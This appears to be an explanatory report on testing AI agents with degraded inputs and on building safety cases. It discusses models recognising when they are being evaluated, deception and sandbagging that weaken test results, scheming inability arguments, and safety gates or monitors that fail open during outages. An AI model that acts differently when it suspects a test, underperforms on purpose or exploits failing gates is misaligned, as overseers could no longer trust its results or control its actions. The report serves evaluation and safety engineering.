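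Behaviour labels can be reliable when the rules are precise. Three human reviewers of SSCBench runs worked from written definitions, practised on five examples and then agreed closely (κ = 0.97) on whether the agent had relied on the false information. Automated judges did worse. One wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had received false information but had not relied on it, compared with 8 of 39 clean runs. Checking that judge only on clean runs would have overstated its accuracy.

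False reports distort results most when real violations are rare. Suppose the true violation rate is 2% with clean inputs and 5% with degraded inputs, and a judge wrongly flags 3% of the runs in which the agent followed the rules. The measured rates would be 4.9% and 7.9%, and detecting the difference would take about 1,100 runs per condition instead of 585. About 60% of the flagged runs in the clean condition would be false alarms. Software that checks which files were uploaded, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, avoids most of this error. A judge's labels are still useful for explaining why violations happened.

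### Choosing realistic faults

Many faults are too rare or too dangerous for testers to wait for them to happen naturally, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 tool calls and a run makes 20 calls, only about 2% of runs will contain it, so collecting 585 such runs would take about 29,500 runs. Injecting the fault into every run produces the same number of cases with about a fiftieth of the runs, and the tester can then use logs to estimate how often the fault occurs in practice.

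The right mix of faults for a test depends on the tools the agent uses. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of agents in everyday software, errors in the command or script caused 53.3% of failed command-line calls. Missing files or paths caused 59.5% of failed file operations, and every failure in the messaging tools was a runtime error. A test that used the same mix for every tool would misrepresent how all three fail.

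Published research is a poor substitute for logs. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared failures in the research literature with those that developers reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The share of failures that occurred in carrying out actions was 48 percentage points higher in the GitHub reports than in the literature. GitHub reports aren't a neutral sample either, because people report only the failures they notice.

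Error logs have the same weakness, since a silent fault leaves no error to record. To estimate how common silent faults are, an operator has to sample calls that appeared to succeed and compare their results with the original data. The system in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* shortened tool results without raising an error, so a count of error messages would have missed every one.

A realistic fault also has to reach the model in a realistic form. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) studies how the way an error is delivered changes an agent's next action, and describes several popular frameworks that handle errors differently. One retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance for the model, while another turns the error into a message that the developer can customise. If a tester injects the fault where the tool connects to the scaffold, before the framework handles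 the error, the model sees what it would see in deployment.

Combinations of faults are harder to cover. The nine fault types in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* form 36 pairs, and testing each pair with 585 runs would take 21,060 runs for one model. Testing pairs at random would waste most of those runs. Software engineers use a more selective method called lineage-driven fault injection, which targets the components whose failure is most likely to spoil the result. For the upload agent, one obvious combination to test is a scanner that times out repeatedly until the error messages trigger compaction. The tester would run the agent with both faults, with each fault alone, and with neither, to see whether the two together do more damage than their separate effects suggest.

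Even a test with a realistic fault may measure a habit that the agent shows in only one setting. Adeniji and colleagues found that several models sometimes repeated a suspicious calculation in arithmetic problems, but none did so with the same calculator in chemistry tasks. Testers should therefore keep some tasks and fault types out of training and report the results on them separately, much as Dip and colleagues did when they tested their count-checking software on new fault types.

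### Can a model recognise an injected fault?

A model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that believes a real tool has failed. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 746 records of tests and real use to twelve models and asked them which were which. The models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of three companies beat its predecessors, so models released since then may be better still. Models would probably recognise fewer tests without being asked.

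Faults can themselves make an agent suspect a test. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that were impossible because files or connections were missing. The agents' most common suspicion was that someone was testing whether they would fabricate an answer. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents took equipment readings of zero and placeholder names as signs of a simulation. A tool that fails in 40% of calls might also arouse suspicion.

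Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of runs and suspected an alignment test in 14%. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first reported that GPT-5 deceived less often when it suspected a test. After improving its grading, Apollo found that differences between test environments explained this pattern, and that there was no consistent link between suspicion and deception within individual environments.

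Experiments that directly change how strongly a model suspects it is being tested have also had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In one, strengthening or weakening the internal signal for "this is a test" changed safety-related behaviour, but in different directions for different models. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open-weight reasoning models. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a high recognition score doesn't prove that a model's test results are misleading. Some evaluators still consider the risk serious. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined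 to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

The likely direction of the error depends on which property the test measures. A model that suspects it is being tested for honesty has a reason to admit its search failed, which would make it look more honest than it is in use. If a model believes its surroundings are simulated, it may take risks it would avoid with a real system and so look more reckless than it is.

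A tester can measure whether agents behave differently when a fault looks artificial by running each fault in an obvious and a realistic version, such as a generic "tool error" and an exact copy of a timeout from the company's logs. If agents admit the failure in 98% of runs with the obvious version and 80% with the realistic one, 80% is the better estimate for deployment. Equal rates would be reassuring only if the model found the realistic version harder to recognise as injected. The tester can check this by showing the model an injected fault and a real one and asking which was injected.

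## What can a safety case claim about degraded inputs?

A realistic fault test measures how often an agent breaks a rule under stated conditions. The developer must still decide whether the agent is safe enough to release, and a safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that states the conditions of use. Reviewers also look for "defeaters", reasons the argument could fail.

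The table shows these parts for a published template about hacking and for the upload agent.

| Part | Hacking template | Upload agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot make an unskilled attacker as effective as a trained one | The agent does not send unscanned reports |
| Argument | A model that fails hacking exercises lacks the skill | An agent that scans in tests will scan in use |
| Evidence | Scores on the exercises | 300 test runs without a violation |
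| Conditions of use | Real conditions resemble the test | The scanner works and the rule stays in the context |
| Reason for doubt | Attackers may have better training data than the testers | A summary may omit the rule |

Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A degraded condition that nobody tested therefore counts against the developer, unless the safety case's scope excludes it.

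### Where clean inputs enter the argument

The hacking template comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It is an inability argument, and it moves from a broad claim to a test score in four steps:

1. The developer lists ways the model could help an attacker. In the main example, a person without hacking skills uses it to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
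2. The developer chooses exercises that need the same skills, such as finding a string of text hidden in a target system.
3. Experiments or expert estimates establish how well people at different skill levels would do.
4. The model, or a person working with it, scores below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

A model's failure on a set of exercises is evidence that it is bad at finding vulnerabilities only if the exercises and test conditions represent real ones. Goemans and colleagues treat this assumption as a separate claim that needs its own support. A developer may defend the choice of exercises at length but never mention that every tool worked, so an assumption of clean inputs can go unnoticed.

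Another supporting claim is that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues discuss two ways this could be false. The testers may not have tried hard enough with prompts, tools and extra training, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. They assume, without offering evidence, that these are the only important causes. A tool that crashes during the test is a third cause, although the independent review of results they recommend might catch it.

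Each extra assumption lowers confidence in the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studied a fragment of the template with seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, each component needed about 99.3% confidence, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If a developer then adds an eighth component, "the result also holds with degraded inputs", and is 80% confident in it, overall confidence falls to about 76%, assuming the components are independent.

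Developers can no longer use this template for GPT-6 Astra because the model succeeded in the Zero Energy test. The template is still useful for weaker models and for other dangerous capabilities.

### Do faults make a dangerous agent safer?

A developer might reply that degraded inputs can only strengthen an inability argument. If a model cannot break into a network when its tools work, it is even less likely to succeed when they crash. Its score on clean inputs would then be an upper limit on the danger. Capability research gives this some support, because tool faults usually lower agents' scores.

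The reply is sound if the clean test drew out the model's full ability and real use does not supply help that the test lacked. Accidental faults in the test can keep the model from showing its full ability. In real use, a long, cluttered context may distract an agent, but it may also contain a password from an old log. Some faults also widen an agent's access, as the configuration mistake in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did.

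Inability arguments have another advantage. Goemans and colleagues define inability as lacking a capability even without safeguards, so a monitor that crashes after release does not weaken the case. They contrast this with control arguments, which depend on safeguards, and trustworthiness arguments, which hold that a system will behave well even though it could cause harm. The developer needs evidence that the safeguards work during faults to make a control argument, or that the system behaves well during faults to make a trustworthiness argument.

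Claims about honesty, refusals and obedience to rules are mostly of this last kind, and a loss of capability does not make them more likely to hold. An agent needs no new skill to upload a report after the scanner fails, present half of a revenue table as the total, or accept a harmful request it would have refused in a short chat.

A less capable agent may even break more rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, placed software checks between agents and an airline's booking system. The checks blocked at least one proposed change in 33% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 17% of runs with the stronger GPT-5.2. The checks wrongly blocked some changes, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often each model proposed changes that broke the rules.

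Severe accidents do not require unusual skill either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that predate AI agents. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both companies had privileged access to important systems, and their ordinary controls failed.

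### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and used tests to argue that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

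Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's safety case and published their findings in April 2026. They could not tell whether DeepMind's claim covered only the model, the model with its scaffold, or the whole system of tools, memory, monitors and human overseers. They wrote their own description of the system, which had eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

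An agent with tools can combine harmless-looking steps, such as reading a file and changing a setting, into a harmful sequence. The scaffold and tools may then partly make up for the model's own lack of stealth.

The reviewers had a similar concern about accumulated context. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on the model noticing that it had to change a configuration file. The tests also mostly covered a single session, whereas a deployed agent could learn about its surroundings gradually from prompts, retrieved documents, tool results and stored notes. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

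These concerns are mainly about inputs that make an agent more capable, so the review is not direct evidence about faulty tools. It does reveal the same weakness in the argument, because DeepMind drew a conclusion about a deployed system from tests of something narrower. The reviewers also describe an accident that the safety case would miss, in which the agent needs neither stealth nor awareness of its situation. An engineer gives a coding agent too much access, the agent changes some server settings, and a colleague approves the change without seeing the risk. The servers later fail under ordinary load.

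The reviewers may have been too demanding if DeepMind meant the case as research. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release, but they judged it by the standards they would expect for such a decision. They also praised the argument's clear structure and noted that DeepMind itself had listed several of the doubts, including the possibility that better scaffolds would raise scores.

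DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review contains no reply from the company.

### From 300 clean runs to an overall rate

Suppose the upload agent completes 300 clean runs without sending an unscanned report. If its true violation rate is p₀, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p₀)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p₀ is about 1%, so the developer can state a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the violation rate in clean runs.

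The overall rate also depends on degraded runs. If w is the share of deployed runs with degraded inputs and p_c is the violation rate in those runs, the overall rate is

r = (1 − w) × p₀ + w × p_c.

For illustration, suppose w = 10% and p_c = 30%. The 10% is an assumption, and the 30% is the rate Chen found after compaction, in runs that all ended with a request for the prohibited action. Even if the agent never breaks the rule in clean runs, the overall rate is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. If the clean rate is at its upper bound of 1%, the overall rate is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 3.9%.

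| Degraded runs | Violations in degraded runs | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% to 1.3% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.0% to 3.9% |
| 10% | 60% | 6.0% to 6.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 9.0% to 9.7% |

In the last three rows, most of the risk comes from the degraded runs, so more clean testing would barely change the estimate. Even 3,000 clean runs without a violation would only lower the range in the third row to 3.0% to 3.1%.

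The mix of test cases therefore matters as much as their number. If the developer had drawn the 300 runs at random from real use, and 3% of such runs contained violations, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 9,000. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a simpler example with software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The software scores 94% on a test set that is mostly cats and 86% on one that is mostly dogs. The correct figure for the proportions of cats and dogs found in Germany is 90.7%.

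The range from 3.0% to 3.9% is also too narrow, because it treats w and p_c as known. If the 30% came from 9 violations in 30 degraded runs, the 95% interval for p_c would be about 15% to 49%, and the overall rate could be from about 1.5% to 5.8%. Narrowing the interval for p_c takes many more runs, and a developer without usage logs cannot estimate w.

The violation rate in clean runs may not be close to zero either. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on business software, including tasks with explicit prohibitions. In 2,640 trials of those tasks, agents passed every check for prohibited actions 91.2% of the time, a violation rate of 8.8%. If clean runs had that rate and the assumptions about degraded runs stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 10.9%. Nearly three-quarters of violations would then happen in clean runs, so a developer who concentrated on faults would be addressing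 the smaller source of violations.

### Narrowing the conditions of use

One option is for the developer to state that the evaluation result applies only while the tools work and the scaffold has not summarised the context. This is quick to do and avoids claiming more than the evidence supports.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example of a company, RobotCorp, that uses a coding agent. The example lists what RobotCorp assures, what it relies on without assuring, and what is out of scope. RobotCorp assures the agent as it has configured it, but treats the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent as part of the environment. A similar list for the upload agent would state whether the company assures the scanner or relies on it without assuring it.

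A written limit does not stop anyone from using the agent outside it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, proposes software that checks whether the developer has approved the agent for current conditions. If not, the software restricts the agent's plans, hands control to a person or brings the agent to a safe stop.

Stopping degraded runs leaves work unfinished. Suppose 10% of runs are degraded, the agent breaks the rule in 30% of those, and the software recognises and stops four in five degraded runs. About 8% of all runs would end early. Violations from degraded inputs would fall from 3% of all runs to about 0.65% of the runs that continue.

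Degraded runs can be hard to recognise. Software can easily detect a timeout or count how often the scaffold has summarised the context, but it is harder to detect that a scanner read 3 of 40 pages and reported success. A limit such as "only when scans are complete" therefore keeps the developer's claim accurate but does less to protect users, because an incomplete scan can go unnoticed.

### Testing across the conditions

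The developer can instead keep the wider claim and test it. Testing is often the only option for behaviour that software cannot check, such as whether an agent admits that it is missing data or recognises a harmful request late in a conversation. It also replaces an assumed 30% with a measured rate, which may be much lower.

A method from software engineering illustrates how much a few degraded runs can add. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020), testers divide use into classes and estimate the risk in each. If a class makes up a share w of use and has passed t tests without a failure, it adds

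w / (t + 2)

to the estimated failure rate. An untested class therefore counts as if it failed half the time.

| Test runs without a failure | Clean part (90% of use) | Degraded part (10% of use) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clean, 0 degraded | 0.30% | 5.00% | 5.3% |
| 200 clean, 100 degraded | 0.45% | 0.10% | 0.5% |

Moving 100 of the 300 runs to degraded conditions cuts the estimate by about nine-tenths if the agent passes them all. These estimates are averages, not 95% upper bounds, and the starting assumption of one-half is a convention. They still give a good reason not to use all 300 runs to test clean conditions.

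The method also allows for changes after release. If the degraded share rose from 10% to 30%, the second estimate would rise from 0.54% to 0.64%. About 50 more degraded runs without a failure would bring it back down.

Each kind of fault has to be tested separately, and detecting a small difference can take hundreds of runs per fault. Testers also have to think of a fault before they can test it. Testing doesn't lower the violation rate, so a developer who measures a rate of 30% still has to repair the agent, exclude the condition or block the violations.

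### Enforcing requirements in software

Blocking is attractive to safety engineers because it does not depend on the agent's judgment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases that rest mainly on finding no problems at release. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers reduce risks throughout design and development, and that tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one part of that work.

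The experiment by Reddy and colleagues is a strong practical argument for enforcement. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which the booking system accepts changes that the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any error message. Four software checks, or gates, raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody repeated that test. Blocking a forbidden change gave the agents a chance to find a permitted one, so the added safety did not reduce the amount of work they completed.

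The gates varied greatly in quality. One produced nearly all the improvement and made no mistakes in 161 blocks, while another was right in only 5% of its blocks. A developer therefore has to test each gate separately, because the average can be good even when one gate mostly blocks legitimate work.

Gates can also receive degraded inputs. If one of these gates crashed, the software allowed the agent's action to go ahead, which engineers call "failing open". Suppose a gate stops every violation while it works, but an outage that affects the agent's tools also disables the gate in half of the degraded runs. With the earlier figures, the violation rate from degraded runs would fall only from 3% to 1.5%, although someone who had tested the gate only with working tools would have predicted zero. A gate that blocks every action when it crashes avoids this problem, but then an outage that disables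 the gate also stops all of the agent's work.

Some rules are beyond the reach of an exact gate. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, compares three rules for an assistant that handles emails and payments:

- Never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user withdraws access.
- Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient.

Software can enforce the transfer limit and the ban on sending after withdrawal by keeping a record of past actions. To enforce the last rule, it has to judge whether an email contains personal data, and that judgment can be wrong. If the developer makes the judge stricter, it misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate emails. Ray proves that once the judge makes the best possible use of its information, no other method using the same information can avoid this trade-off.

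A developer can calibrate such a judge to keep the rate of missed violations below a chosen limit. Ray's guarantee assumes that the violations used for calibration resemble those in deployment, so it would not cover a judge calibrated on complete documents and then used on documents with missing pages.

For the upload agent, enforcement suits the scanning rule best, because software can check for a scan record. Honesty about missing data and refusal of harmful requests need tests under degraded conditions, since no gate can catch every false statement or harmful purpose. Narrowing the safety case works best for excluding conditions that software can detect and users can do without, such as very long sessions. A developer who used it to exclude partial scans would leave out a risk that neither the software nor the user can detect.

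### Wording the claim

A weak version of the upload claim would be:

> The agent does not send reports without scanning them for private data.

The only evidence is 300 clean runs, yet the sentence covers every scanner, session length and future version. It also treats a low measured rate as zero. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that developers can choose between a very strong claim in which they have less confidence and a weaker, numerical claim in which they have more. A defensible version takes the second course:

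> With its current model, scaffold and tools, the agent tries to send an unscanned report in at most 1% of sessions in which the tools work and the scaffold has not summarised the context (95% confidence, 300 runs). In every session, separate software blocks any report that has no scan record for its current version. This claim does not cover scans that miss pages but return a success status.

The sentence about blocking needs its own evidence, including tests in which the scanner fails, the context has been summarised and the blocking software loses its connection to the scan records. The customer learns from the last sentence that a risk remains, which someone could reduce by, for example, comparing the number of pages scanned with the number in the file.

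A claim with so many conditions could be useless to a customer who cannot control them if sessions often fell outside those conditions and the developer did not disclose this. Publishing how often sessions fall outside the conditions would let the customer judge whether the claim is useful.

The claim also needs an end date or a set of events that would end it. DeepMind applied its scheming case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this limit to anything measurable. Goemans and colleagues require a monitoring plan, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. For the upload agent, the triggers could be as follows.

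| What the developer monitors | What triggers a revision |
|---|---|
| Attempts to send unscanned reports while the tools work and the full context remains | 16 or more in 1,000 sessions |
| Unscanned reports that get past the blocking software | One |
| Sessions with tool errors or summarised contexts | A share above the level assumed in the risk estimate |
| Scans that reported success, checked by hand against the files | Any scan with missing pages |
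| The system itself | A new model, scaffold, summariser or scanner |

The threshold of 16 allows for chance. If the true rate were 1%, the developer would expect about 10 attempts in 1,000 sessions, and the probability of seeing 16 or more would be less than 5%. The developer checks scans by hand because partial scans leave no error in the logs. It also watches the summariser because a new summariser may drop more rules.

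Monitoring may still catch a problem too late, since an agent can do damage faster than people can respond. Goemans and colleagues also warn that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The developer should therefore set the thresholds before release and name someone with the authority to stop the agent when it crosses one.
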